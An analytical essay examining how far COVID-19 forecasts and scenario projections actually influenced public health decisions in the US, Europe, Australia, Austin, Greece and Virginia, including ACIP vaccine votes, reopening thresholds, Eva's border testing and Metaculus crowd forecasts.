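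The Scenario Hub devoted its ninth round to this question. Two scenarios had vaccination starting on 1 November and two had none. Two included an imaginary variant that spread 50% more easily than Delta. The Hub published the results on 22 September, almost six weeks before the committee voted. Borchering, Mullany and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children ages 5–11 years*, give the projected effect of vaccination on people of all ages up to mid-March:

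| | No new variant | More transmissible variant |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7.2% fewer (430,000) | 10.1% fewer (860,000) |
| Hospital admissions | 8.7% fewer (47,000) | 11.8% fewer (93,000) |
| Deaths | 9.2% fewer | 12.3% fewer |

The models' projections differed more for deaths than for cases. Without a new variant, the confidence interval for deaths ran from a 20% reduction to a 2% increase.

CDC staff presented the projections to the committee on 2 November, telling members that vaccinating the age group would cut cases by about 8%, or 600,000, by March. The projections were one part of a long presentation that also covered the risk of heart inflammation and the manufacturer's trial, in which the vaccine was 91% effective against symptomatic illness. The committee voted 14 to 0 in favour, and children began receiving the vaccine immediately.

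Loo and colleagues say, fairly, that the committee "directly used" the round as evidence, but the recommendation would almost certainly have passed anyway. It would have failed only if at least half the members had voted the other way without the projection. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already authorised the vaccine, after its own advisers had supported it by 17 votes to 0 with one abstention. The White House had announced in October that it had enough doses for all 28 million children in the age group. In May, the committee had recommended the same vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds, before the Hub had run a round on vaccinating children.

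The projection may have made some members more comfortable with vaccinating children partly for other people's benefit. If so, they were relying on a projection that was too optimistic. The modellers assumed that more than half of the age group would have had two doses by mid-March, but only 26% had. They also assumed that the vaccine would work as well against a new variant as against Delta, but it was much less effective against Omicron, and its protection faded within a few months. The modellers could not have known about Omicron in September, but they could have tested a lower uptake.

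### Boosters and the later votes

The Hub's second major claim concerns autumn 2022, when the committee considered boosters adapted to Omicron. The projections compared offering them to all adults with offering them only to people aged 50 and over. If about as many adults took the booster as usually have a flu vaccine, the broader offer would reduce hospital admissions by more than 20% and deaths by more than 15%. Loo and colleagues take these figures from the committee's published recommendation, which is good evidence that the committee considered them.

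Again, the government had already prepared. By the end of July it had ordered 171 million doses, far more than the country's roughly 120 million people aged 50 and over could use. On 1 September the committee recommended the boosters for everyone aged 12 and over, with one vote against.

Loo and colleagues also say that the projections supported the White House's push to have the boosters ready in September rather than November. This could be the Hub's most important effect, because it would mean that officials changed a date after seeing a projection, as British ministers did in June 2021. But the evidence is much weaker than in the British case. Only the Hub's members report the connection, and they do not say that the White House would otherwise have waited. In July 2022 *The New York Times* instead attributed the September date to the manufacturers' promise to deliver by then.

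The Hub went on to model the yearly vaccination campaigns. Jung, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines*, projected two years from April 2023, and Loo, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025*, projected the year from April 2024. Both groups found that recommending the vaccine for everyone would prevent more illness than recommending it for a narrower group:

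| ACIP vote | Choice that the Hub modelled | Extra admissions prevented by the broader option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Ages 5 to 11, or not | 47,000 in four months | Broader, 14–0 |
| September 2022 | All adults, or 50 and over | More than 20% | Broader, 13–1 |
| September 2023 | Everyone, or 65 and over | 198,000 in two years | Broader, 13–1 |
| June 2024 | Everyone, or high-risk groups | 28,000 in one year | Broader, 11–0 |

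(The 2021 figure assumes no new variant. Those for 2023 and 2024 assume that the virus evolves quickly.)

The committee chose the broader option every time, in line with the projections. This agreement is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because a committee that generally favoured broad vaccination would have voted the same way without the projections. Vaccinating more people also nearly always looked better in the projections, because they counted hospital admissions and deaths but not the cost of the doses or their side effects.

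The estimated extra benefit of vaccinating everyone also shrank. Jung and colleagues had assumed that 65% of people aged 65 and over would take each year's vaccine, but only about 39% took the first one. Using the lower figure for 2024–25, Loo and colleagues estimated that vaccinating everyone would prevent about 2,000 more deaths than vaccinating only high-risk groups. Roughly half of those deaths would be among people aged 65 and over, who would catch the virus less often from others. That indirect protection depends on how well the vaccine prevents infection, and each team made its own assumption about this.

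### The change of policy in 2025

On 27 May 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the CDC would no longer recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. ACIP had not voted on the change. Two weeks later Kennedy dismissed all 17 of its members and began appointing replacements. On 19 September the new committee voted to replace the routine recommendation with individual decisions made after talking to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. The CDC adopted this in October.

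The day before the vote, Loo and colleagues published an analysis of the 2024–25 projections, which concluded that recommending the vaccine for everyone could save thousands more lives. The projections had been public since June 2024, so a lack of modelling does not explain the new policy. Kennedy had criticised the vaccines for years, and he replaced the people whose job was to weigh this kind of evidence.

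The old committee, however, was already discussing a narrower recommendation in April 2025, before Kennedy intervened, and about three-quarters of the group preparing its COVID-19 advice supported one, so it was not simply following the projections. Britain and several other countries were offering the vaccine only to older and vulnerable people. An adviser could reasonably accept that a universal recommendation would prevent 28,000 admissions and still think the benefit too small to justify urging every healthy young adult to have a yearly dose. The projections had also put the main peak in December or January, but the larger wave came in August 2024. Reported deaths did mostly stay within the projected range.

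ACIP clearly considered the Scenario Hub's projections in 2021 and 2022, and no one has shown as much for the Forecast Hub. There is no good evidence that the projections decided any vote. The fullest accounts of their influence come from the Hub's own members. *Public health impact of the U.S. Scenario Modeling Hub* (Borchering, Healy and colleagues, 2023) gives the CDC's account, but it is not independent, because Rebecca Borchering had also led the study of childhood vaccination.

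### The European hubs

European Union countries set their own restrictions and run their own vaccination programmes. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency, can only advise them. To change a decision, a European hub therefore had to influence the ECDC, which then had to influence a government.

Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine launched the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub in March 2021 with the ECDC's support. It published weekly forecasts for 32 countries. By then, many governments had their own modellers. Nunes and colleagues report that France used regional forecasts when deciding on lockdowns and moving hospital patients between regions, but French teams, notably at the Institut Pasteur, were producing such forecasts before the Hub existed. The Hub sent its forecasts to the ECDC, but there is no sign that they changed a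 national decision.

The European Scenario Hub followed in March 2022 because the ECDC wanted help with longer-term planning. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) describe in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* how ECDC staff and modellers designed the scenarios together in workshops about every two weeks. The second round, in mid-2022, compared offering a second booster that autumn to everyone over 18 with offering it only to people over 60, under different assumptions about how well the vaccine would work.

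The ECDC's staff wanted to know how many people would fall ill over the whole period and when the epidemic would peak. They could not work out either from the usual submissions, which gave only a range for each week. Nobody can add up weekly ranges correctly, because a simulated epidemic that is severe in October may be mild in January. The Hub therefore began collecting up to 100 complete simulated epidemics from each model. With these, the researchers could report that 10% of the simulations had a higher total than the previous year. The American Scenario Hub also began asking for complete simulations in its later rounds.

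ECDC staff helped to set the questions and said which results they needed, which shows that the agency seriously considered the projections. But the round probably came too late for the most important advice. The ECDC and the European Medicines Agency recommended second boosters for people aged 60 to 79 on 11 July 2022, and the projections began on 24 July. The results could still have informed the agencies' later advice on the autumn campaigns, though few governments could have relied on them directly. The Hub had asked for projections for 32 countries, but in this round only Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain had projections from at least three models.

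### The hubs and the CDC's forecasting centre in 2026

The CDC has brought much of this work inside the agency. In April 2022 it opened the Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, and it later added Insight Net, a national network of universities, health departments and companies. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, by members of the network, attributes these changes to problems in early 2020, when state and local health departments needed projections but had few people who could make or interpret them, so they had to improvise partnerships with universities.

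The original COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped accepting forecasts on 1 May 2024, just as a federal requirement for hospitals to report their COVID-19 admissions lapsed. Fewer than three-quarters of hospitals reported over the next six months. The country therefore had neither the Hub's forecasts nor complete hospital data during the large summer wave of 2024. Reporting recovered in November, and the CDC's centre was running the Forecast Hub by the end of that year.

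The centre still ran the hub in 2026, and in February it added forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19. The CDC was also still coordinating influenza forecasts. About 30 academic and industry partners had contributed to these in the 2024–25 season.

State officials seem to want this work to continue. Kerr and colleagues cite a survey in which 45 of 50 states and territories said that predictive modelling would help them make decisions in the next emergency. It is less clear how they would use it, and Loo and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the Scenario Hub's team had more to learn about how officials had used its projections.

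## Did forecasts count for more when they were built into the decision process?

The American hubs published their forecasts and left officials to decide what to do with them. Some governments made closer arrangements. Australia paid a small group of forecasters to report weekly to its public health committees. The city of Austin, Texas, tied its alert levels to hospital admissions, and Greece had an algorithm choose which travellers to test at its borders. If forecasts change decisions more often when officials have planned in advance how to use them, the effect should be visible in these places.

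### Australia's contracted forecasters

The Australian consortium had far fewer models than the US hub, but its members knew in detail how each one worked. Two teams simulated how the virus spread through a population, and a third simulated chains of infection. The fourth, at Monash University, did not model transmission and extrapolated from patterns in case counts around the world. Each ensemble combined three models on average. If a team submitted several versions of its model, the versions split that team's weight.

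At their weekly reviews, the teams left out any model whose recent forecasts had been consistently too high or too low. They also left out models that followed the last few days of case counts too closely, because those counts were always incomplete. If a number looked odd, they could ask the health departments that supplied the data whether it was real.

Several members of the consortium sat on public health committees. The most senior of these, the Australian Health Protection Principal Committee, includes the chief health officer of every state and territory. The forecasters could therefore explain their results directly to people who advised the governments that set the restrictions.

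Moss and colleagues evaluated about 100,000 of the consortium's daily predictions, made between July 2020 and December 2022. The ensemble was the best or second-best forecast two-thirds of the time. Its typical error was very roughly 18% one week ahead and 50% four weeks ahead. Until late 2021, while Australia was still suppressing outbreaks, almost exactly half of the outcomes fell inside the 50% intervals, as they should. Forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were usually too low, and those made within a week of it were usually too high.

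This evaluation compares the ensemble only with its component models, not with a simple forecast of no change. We therefore can't use it to judge how much officials learned from the forecasts beyond what they could have learned from recent case counts.

The consortium never formally assessed how officials interpreted its reports, but it changed its charts as it learned how people read them. For example, it drew a few individual simulated epidemics over the shaded ranges so that nobody would mistake the edge of a range for a predicted course. It also plotted the previous forecast against what had happened since, which helped officials judge how much to trust the new one. These changes suggest that officials were looking at the forecasts, but not that they acted on them.

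### Victoria's reopening

In May 2020 the virus escaped from hotels in Victoria used to quarantine travellers. The outbreak grew into Australia's second wave, and Melbourne went back into lockdown in July. *Forecasting COVID-19 activity in Australia to support pandemic response* (Moss, Price and colleagues, 2023) examines how one of the consortium's models performed during that wave.

The model gave a fairly good warning. Its forecast of 24 June was the first to include a large outbreak as a possibility, and on 1 July it forecast that one was likely. But on 8 July it confidently predicted a decline, because the health system was struggling with record case numbers and had fallen behind in reporting them, which made cases appear to have dropped at the end of June. Victoria had already announced the lockdown by then, but if the government had waited for this forecast, it would have had a reason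 to delay.

By early September cases were falling, and the state government published a plan for lifting restrictions in steps. Each step depended partly on the average daily new cases over the previous 14 days. The consortium then calculated how likely the state was to meet each threshold by each date.

The calculation is simple because every team submitted complete simulated epidemics. Suppose the threshold is an average of 10 cases a day and three teams have each supplied 2,000 simulations. For each simulation, the forecasters find the average on 9 October by adding up the daily cases from 26 September to 9 October, using reported numbers for any days that have already passed, and dividing by 14. A total of 126 gives an average of 9, which meets the threshold. If 4,200 of the 6,000 simulations have met the threshold by 9 October, the forecast probability is 70%.

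The 2023 paper lists what its model had forecast before each threshold was met:

| Threshold (average cases a day) | First met | Date of forecast | Forecast probability of meeting it by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 September | 19 August | 47% |
| 50 | 13 September | 26 August | 64% |
| 25 | 22 September | 26 August | 64% |
| 10 | 9 October | 23 September | 68% |
| 5 | 21 October | 23 September | 73% |

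The forecast for the 10-case threshold was the least stable. The model's estimate of the chance of meeting it on time rose from 23% three weeks ahead to 68% a week later. Cases were hovering around 10 a day, so a small change in the data changed the estimate a lot.

These are respectable forecasts, but the table may overstate how good they were. It gives the probability for the date each threshold was met, which nobody knew beforehand. A model that always predicted a rapid decline would also have scored well. A fairer test would check whether the state met the threshold about 70% of the time when the model gave a 70% chance, but four thresholds in one epidemic are too few for that.

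The consortium sent the probabilities to the Victorian government throughout September and October. Officials needed this information, and it was expressed in the terms of the government's own plan. However, the plan depended on reported cases, so the forecasts could help the government prepare for a step but not determine whether the government took it.

Even the thresholds did not bind ministers. On 27 September the premier, Daniel Andrews, brought forward the target date for the next major step from 26 to 19 October. The latest forecast had been encouraging, but cases were also falling faster than planned, and neither paper attributes the change to the forecast. On 19 October the average was 7.7, above the limit of 5, and most shops and restaurants stayed closed. By 25 October the average was low enough, but Andrews waited another day for test results from an outbreak in the northern suburbs.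 On 26 October the state reported no new cases, and Andrews announced the reopening. Seven cases from the previous fortnight had no known source, although the plan had called for fewer than five.

Modelling may have mattered more when the government chose the thresholds. A separate group at the University of Melbourne had simulated what would happen if the state reopened at different case numbers, and the government used this work to justify waiting until cases were very low. These simulations were scenario projections rather than forecasts, and ministers had them before committing to a plan.

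### Omicron in Australia

The consortium's best forecast came in June 2022. On 11 June it predicted that cases would keep falling in every state and territory, in line with the latest counts. Five days later it received genetic data from New South Wales, which it could use to estimate how much faster the BA.5 variant of Omicron was spreading than the earlier ones. Two of the teams added this difference to their models, and the next forecasts showed cases rising everywhere. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July.

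Moss and colleagues write that these forecasts "helped convince public health stakeholders" that the decline would not last. This is believable because the case counts did not yet show the coming rise. Officials could have inferred it from the genetic data, or from countries where BA.5 had already spread, but the forecasts presented that information in a form they were used to reading. Moss and colleagues don't name a measure that followed. Australia offered fourth vaccine doses to more people on 7 July, but by then cases were visibly rising.

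The forecasts for the first Omicron wave, in January 2022, were much worse. So many people were off work that food deliveries failed and shoppers began panic buying, and every government wanted to know when the wave would peak. The consortium's forecasts put the peaks about two weeks too late. Two teams tried assuming that more infections were going unreported or that immunity varied between people, but when they refitted their models to the case counts, other parts of the models changed to compensate and the predicted peaks were still too late.

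Moss and colleagues still think the forecasts were useful because they showed governments that cases would fall within weeks rather than months. That may have reassured ministers, but they had another reason to expect a quick fall, since South Africa's wave had already risen and fallen quickly. A two-week error also matters a great deal to someone working out how many lorry drivers will be available next Monday.

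The consortium judged some of its other errors generously, counting a forecast as a success when cases came in below it and a new restriction could plausibly explain the difference. This is reasonable if the restriction is known and its likely effect is large enough, but the forecasters themselves decided when that explanation applied.

### Austin's alert stages

Austin's system began in spring 2020 with a task force of scientists, hospital managers and city officials. They agreed that the system should keep hospitals from being overwhelmed and keep strict measures as short as possible. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) explains how the modellers turned those aims into a rule.

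The rule used the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. When the average rose above a threshold, the city would move to a stricter stage, and when it fell below it, the city could relax restrictions. Admissions predicted the number of patients in intensive care much better than case counts did. Fox, Lachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*, found a correlation of 0.94 between admissions and the number of patients in intensive care six days later. For reported cases, the best correlation was 0.68, with intensive care numbers five days later.

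To choose the thresholds, the modellers simulated the epidemic 300 times under many possible rules. They kept the rules that held at least 95% of the simulations within the city's intensive care capacity, then picked the one with the lowest total cost. They set each stage's daily cost at ten times that of the stage below, so one day in the strictest stage counted the same as 1,000 days in the mildest. Nobody had measured these costs, but the modellers had at least put a value on the harm done by restrictions, which the Treasury never did for British ministers.

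In October 2020, Yang and colleagues compared their rule with others over a simulated year:

| Rule | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's thresholds | 14 | 2.7% |
| Same method with only two stages | 65 | 1.7% |
| France's rule, based on intensive care occupancy | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard's rule, based on cases | 42 | 0% |

France's rule does badly on both measures because intensive care fills up late in a wave, so restrictions start late and have to last longer. But the comparison favours Austin's rule because the modellers had designed it for this simulation.

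The forecasts helped set the thresholds, but the thresholds applied to actual admissions. Officials therefore had to trust the model when they adopted the rule and whenever the modellers changed it, but they did not have to believe a forecast on the day they acted.

They soon had to change the thresholds. That October, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of the intensive care beds available for COVID-19 patients from 331 to 200, because other patients needed the beds and staff were short. The modellers calculated that the two strictest stages should start earlier. City officials feared that moving the thresholds would damage public trust, so they delayed the announcement until admissions were rising.

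The city entered its strictest stage on 23 December. In the model, this stage meant a stay-at-home order, but the city could do far less because the governor, Greg Abbott, had barred local officials from imposing tighter rules than the state's. On 29 December, the mayor and the head of the county government ordered restaurants to stop serving customers indoors after 10:30 p.m. over the New Year holiday. The state's attorney general sued. Two lower courts let the order stand, but the Supreme Court of Texas blocked it on 1 January, the Texas Tribune (2021) reported. The restriction had applied on New Year's Eve, which local officials counted as a success, according to a later Texas Tribune (2021) article.

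Yang and colleagues had designed the system around aims everybody shared so that it would not face political or legal challenges, but it faced both the first time the city used it to restrict restaurants that winter.

A state rule had more force. The governor's order required restaurants to cut capacity and hospitals to limit elective surgery once COVID-19 patients had made up more than 15% of patients in a region's hospitals for seven days in a row. Austin met that condition on 10 January, and the restrictions followed. The rule used no forecast, but the governor had the power to enforce it.

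The number of patients in intensive care peaked at 190 on 12 January, just below the limit of 200. Yang and colleagues credit the move to the strictest stage. They also point out that the county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by late March 2021, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. But Austin is younger and richer than most of the state, and people may have stayed at home more because of the warning itself than because of any rule. The mayor, Steve Adler, and the city's interim health authority, Mark Escott, were co-authors of the paper, so it is partly the city's assessment of its own policy.

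Austin also published hospital forecasts for the next three weeks. About 93% of daily patient numbers fell inside the forecasts' 95% intervals one week ahead, and 88% three weeks ahead. The largest errors came shortly after the city entered its strictest stage, when the forecasts were too high. Fox and colleagues suggest that people heard the pessimistic forecasts and became more careful.

They also say that the modelling contributed to several decisions, including the stay-at-home order of 24 March 2020 and the opening of an overflow hospital in the convention centre on 9 January 2021. The regular projections can't have contributed to the order, because the team only began giving them to the task force in April, but earlier work by the same modellers may have. The claim about the hospital is more plausible, because intensive care was nearly full when it opened. But the forecasts suggested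 that the city might run out of intensive care beds, not ordinary ones, and most overflow hospitals can't provide intensive care. The site could still have helped by freeing staff and space elsewhere.

*Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response*, the commentary by the Forecast Hub's directors, praises the Austin team for tailoring its results through conversations with city officials. Working this closely with officials was an advantage, but it also makes it hard to find anyone in Austin who could judge the system as an outsider.

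### Greece's border tests

Greece reopened to tourists in summer 2020 with enough laboratory capacity to test about one in six arriving travellers. It originally planned to choose travellers for testing at random, but from 6 August it used Eva, a system that chose them based on where infected travellers had recently come from. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* describes how Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built Eva with the government.

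Every household filled in a form at least a day before arriving, giving its members' country and region of origin, age groups and genders. Eva grouped similar travellers, such as everyone from Madrid, and estimated the share of each group that was currently infected, which is a nowcast rather than a forecast. Each morning Eva assigned the day's tests to the 40 ports and airports, and it updated its estimates when the results came back within 24 to 48 hours.

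Eva used some tests on the groups with the highest estimates and others on groups for which it had little data. If it had tested only the first kind, it would soon have had no recent results for the rest and could have missed a new outbreak among them. Computer scientists call this a balance between exploitation (using what is already known) and exploration (learning more). A program that learns how to strike this balance from the results of its own choices uses reinforcement learning.

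Bastani and colleagues estimate that in August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. They also estimate that it found 25% to 45% more than testing based on each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have. Both estimates rely on Eva's own results because Greece did not run random testing alongside it.

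Testing 17% of travellers at random would catch about 17% of those infected. Greece's system found 1.85 times as many, a large gain per test, but that is still only about 31%. More than two-thirds of infected travellers would have got past the tests. Greece went back into lockdown in November.

Eva nevertheless had a clearer effect on what a government did than any forecast in Australia or Austin. Instead of testing people at random, as it had planned, the government tested those Eva selected, about 5,400 a day. Officials had agreed to this before they knew who would be selected. They still made the larger decisions themselves. For example, Eva's estimates informed the "grey list" of countries whose travellers needed a negative test before departure, but ministers made the final decision because such a list has diplomatic consequences.

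### Arrangements without a trigger

In England, NHS managers used the COVID-19 Early Warning System, which the health service developed in 2020 with Faculty, a London AI company. It forecast admissions and bed use up to three weeks ahead for individual hospital trusts and whole regions. No forecast threshold triggered a required action. The health service and Faculty say the forecasts helped staff plan beds, equipment and postponed operations. This is probably true, since short-term forecasts are most useful for these decisions, but the claim comes from the supplier and its customer, and it does not show how often managers would have planned differently without the system.

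*COVID-19 collaborative modelling for policy response in the Philippines, Malaysia and Vietnam* (Hughes, Ragonnet and colleagues, 2022) describes how modellers in the three countries worked with an Australian team at Monash University, mostly through the World Health Organization. Officials asked how large the next wave would be, what reopening schools would do, or who should get boosters first. In the Philippines, local modellers included the answers in their presentations to the national task force. In Malaysia and Viet Nam, the partners sent policy briefs to health ministries and, in Ho Chi Minh City, to the group advising on the city's recovery.

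The arrangement improved the models. For instance, when the Monash team noticed strange patterns in Philippine death reports, local staff could explain that doctors had trouble classifying COVID-19 deaths and that reports were arriving late. The work was also exhausting, because officials often wanted results within days, and those results could be irrelevant a few weeks later. Many of the modellers had worked on tuberculosis, where a project for policymakers can take months.

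Hughes and colleagues claim less influence than most forecasters do. They say their work helped with planning hospital capacity and with identifying a new variant as the probable cause of a resurgence in the Philippines, but that modelling was only one of several kinds of evidence. To show that governments used their results, they cite official press releases in Viet Nam and the Philippines that mention them. These show that officials considered the projections, at least when deciding what to tell the public. The team generally avoided recommending policies because it had no experts on schools or the economy. This probably made the team easier for governments to work with, but made its work harder to link to any particular decision.

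### Did integration cause the influence?

Forecasts may seem influential in these places only because governments build them into decisions where they already intend to act. Greece had announced that it would reopen its borders before Eva existed. Kimon Drakopoulos, one of Eva's designers, read the announcement and emailed the prime minister with questions, according to USC's *How Greece let in tourists and kept out COVID-19*. He got a reply within three hours, MIT reports. The government was about to let in tens of thousands of people a day and had too few tests, so it had good reason to welcome his help. Austin's task force likewise agreed on its aims before the modellers calculated a threshold, and Victoria had published its plan before the consortium began forecasting when the state would meet it.

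This objection explains why the governments wanted the help, but not everything they did with it. Greece would have reopened without Eva, but it would have tested different people. Austin's leaders wanted to protect intensive care, but they could not have worked out from that aim alone how many daily admissions should trigger the strictest stage. A model can greatly affect what a government does when the government knows its goal but not how to reach it.

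Building forecasts into the decision process had much less effect when officials disagreed about the aim. Austin's mayor and the governor of Texas disagreed about whether to restrict restaurants at all, and setting a threshold could not resolve that disagreement. British modellers were working inside the Cabinet Office by 2021, but ministers followed their projections in June that year and not in December.

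Some of the benefit also came from better data rather than from a seat on a committee. The Australian consortium predicted the BA.5 wave because it received genetic data within days and knew how to use them. An independent team with the same data could have made the same forecast, but would have had more trouble getting chief health officers to listen.

The best available comparison is within Australia, where the consortium produced the same kind of forecast for all eight states and territories every week. New South Wales stopped requiring returning residents to quarantine in November 2021. Western Australia, which had almost no local cases, kept its border restrictions until March 2022. Both governments had the same forecasters and committees, but they chose opposite policies because they were willing to accept different amounts of infection.

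## Did crowd forecasts change any decisions?

The forecasters in Australia and Austin were specialists who used epidemic models. Crowd platforms are open to anyone, from epidemiologists to hobbyists, and can be used for any question that will have a clear answer, such as when a regulator will approve a vaccine. Virginia's health department made the best-documented attempt to use one during the pandemic.

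### How a platform combines forecasts

Participants give a probability for each possible answer and can change it until the question closes. If the answer is a number or a date, they spread their probability over many values. On Metaculus, they do this with sliders that shift and stretch a curve. On Good Judgment Open, another public platform, they divide 100% among several ranges, as McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Chimeric forecasting*.

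A simple average of everyone's forecasts works fairly well, but platforms usually do more. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the forecasting company Hypermind ran a contest from January 2019 to March 2020, in which 562 people answered 61 questions about 19 diseases. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, describe how they combined the answers. They gave more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated often. They kept only the newest 30% of forecasts on each question, averaged them, and then pushed the average towards 0% or 100%.

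Forecasters call the last step extremising. If several people each know a different reason to expect a rise in hospital admissions, and each puts the chance at 70%, the average is too cautious. Anyone who knew all the reasons would be more confident.

In an invented example, the newest three forecasts are 60%, 70% and 80%, and the person who said 80% has twice the weight of each of the others. The weighted average is 72.5%, or odds of about 2.6 to 1. One way to extremise it is to square the odds, which gives about 7 to 1, or 87%. If all three people had read the same newspaper article, though, squaring the odds would make the forecast overconfident, because it would count the same evidence three times.

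### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Like the weighted interval score, it rewards people for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance:

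| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Contests also give people a reason to forecast early. Each day, the Johns Hopkins team compared every participant's score with the median participant's. People who had not yet answered a question received the median score, so they gained nothing until they made a forecast. The best forecaster over six months won $599.

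The contest also showed how much each step of the combination helped. Most questions had more than two possible answers, so these scores come from extended versions of the Brier score, and 0.25 is not the benchmark:

| Forecast | Average score on 54 questions |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.465 |
| Median participant | 0.465 |
| Average of all forecasts | 0.331 |
| Average of the newest 30% | 0.276 |
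| Newest 30%, weighted and extremised | 0.245 |

The median participant did no better than chance, although more than half of the participants were public health professionals. No individual beat the final combined forecast.

### How Virginia chose its questions

The Keep Virginia Safe tournament opened on 29 April 2021 with 21 questions and a $1,000 first prize. Health officials said their existing models were weaker at predicting human behaviour, according to WTVR's *VDH launches online tournament with prize money to help guide COVID policies*. Justin Crow, who coordinated modelling for the Virginia Department of Health, wanted both expert forecasters and ordinary Virginians who could see how their neighbours were behaving.

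The department asked its response teams, such as those for vaccines and testing, what they most needed to know. Metaculus turned their answers into dozens of possible questions, which officials ranked, edited and added to. Metaculus then wrote the final wording and the rules for deciding each answer. The tournament eventually had 86 questions. Some were about cases and hospital admissions, and others were about when federal regulators would authorise a vaccine for children under 12, or whether Virginia would require its employees to be vaccinated.

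In all, 224 people made 14,937 forecasts. Nikos Bosse evaluated them in the project report for Metaculus when 56 of the questions had answers. On 30 questions about quantities, the crowd's final median was within 10% of the result 19 times and within 50% 27 times. On 13 questions about dates, it was within a week of the actual date seven times. The crowd's 50% intervals contained 21 of these 43 outcomes, almost exactly the half they should contain.

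The crowd's average Brier score was 0.15 on the seven yes-or-no questions that had answers. Seven questions are too few to judge its accuracy. If the crowd had given 90% to the wrong answer on an eighth question, its average would have risen to 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%.

Most of these figures are also for the crowd's last forecast on each question, when forecasters knew the most, but an official deciding how many clinics to open needs an early forecast. In a related Virginia tournament that winter, some early forecasts of vaccine uptake were off by ten percentage points, while most final forecasts were within one point.

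Bosse could score the date questions only for events that had already happened, which excluded any that were running late. Every scored event happened on or before the date the crowd had predicted. This suggests that the forecasters expected too much delay, but the exclusion may have made the bias look larger than it was.

### What Virginia's officials did with the forecasts

Staff presented the forecasts at the department's planning meetings, in calls with local health departments and at seminars for the state's epidemiologists. They usually chose forecasts relevant to the topic under discussion and showed them beside case data and the University of Virginia's models. This account is good evidence that officials considered the forecasts, although it comes from the platform that supplied them.

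The project report says the forecasts went to the governor on "at least one critical occasion". A later announcement by Metaculus mentions only the governor's office. Neither account gives the date, the forecast question or what the governor did next. Virginia changed governors in January 2022, during the tournament, so we can't tell which governor received them.

The largest sum connected with the forecasts was $250 million for testing in schools. The department had to decide how to run the programme and where to send resources. The crowd forecast how many school districts would take part, when younger children could be vaccinated and which regions would have surges. These forecasts were relevant to the department's decisions, but the money was already in the budget, and Metaculus doesn't describe officials changing any plan for spending it after seeing a forecast.

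Before the Omicron wave, the department knew how many hospital beds it had and had the university's projections of how many patients would need them, but it couldn't tell from these whether there would be enough staff. The crowd therefore forecast the average pay of travel nurses, who work on short contracts and whose pay rises when hospitals compete for them. According to Metaculus, the forecasts contributed to "key decisions on hospital and workforce flexibility".

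The report doesn't name those decisions. A likely candidate is the limited state of emergency that Governor Ralph Northam declared on 10 January 2022, which allowed hospitals to add beds and made it easier for staff licensed in other states to work in Virginia. If so, officials learned something from the forecast that they could not have learned from their models. But hospitals were already filling and managers were complaining about staff shortages, so Northam would probably have acted without it.

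Metaculus concedes that some questions were useful in policy discussions but "few were linked directly to policy decisions". This is more credible than most claims in this field because it goes against Metaculus's own interest. One or two questions may have been directly linked to decisions, and the nurse-pay forecasts are the most likely candidates.

The tournament also launched too late to inform most of Virginia's decisions about closing and reopening. The state lifted its remaining limits on businesses and gatherings on 28 May 2021, only a month after the launch. The forecasts could still help with testing, vaccination and staffing.

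Some results were also hard to present. One question asked which month would have the most cases, and staff converted the answers into the chance that "the worst was behind us". Forecasts that nobody had updated could still give some probability to several past months, although at most one of those months could have been the peak.

### The university's models and the field hospitals

The same department makes a much stronger claim for the University of Virginia's models. It says they were instrumental in the decision to pause work on field hospitals in 2020, and adds in *Foresight & Analytics* that the pause saved a substantial amount of resources. Officials were already citing the field hospitals as an example of the models' influence when WTVR reported on the tournament in April 2021, so the example predates the later retrospectives.

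The models could influence decisions more easily than the crowd could. Virginia was preparing to spend a lot of money on one project to add hospital beds, and the models estimated whether it would need them. If the projections were lower, the state could stop the work. New York had faced a similar choice and expanded far beyond what it turned out to need.

The university's claim to decisive influence is still uncertain. Officials could see without a model that many ordinary hospital beds were empty, because Virginia had suspended non-urgent surgery in March 2020. The projections helped them estimate how long the beds would stay empty, which they could not observe directly.

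Epidemic models need assumptions about such things as vaccine uptake and how fast a new variant spreads, which modellers often choose themselves. The university and Metaculus later ran two shorter tournaments to support the models and explored using crowd forecasts to set these assumptions. A crowd forecast used this way could affect a decision without any official seeing it, which would make its influence even harder to trace.

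### The second tournament

Metaculus had said that a main goal for future tournaments was to link forecasts to policy decisions. Keep Virginia Safe II opened on 30 January 2023 with $20,000 in prizes and was due to last a year. Metaculus (2023) promised forecasts that would support officials' decisions. The questions expanded to cover influenza and bird flu, and later natural disasters and air quality.

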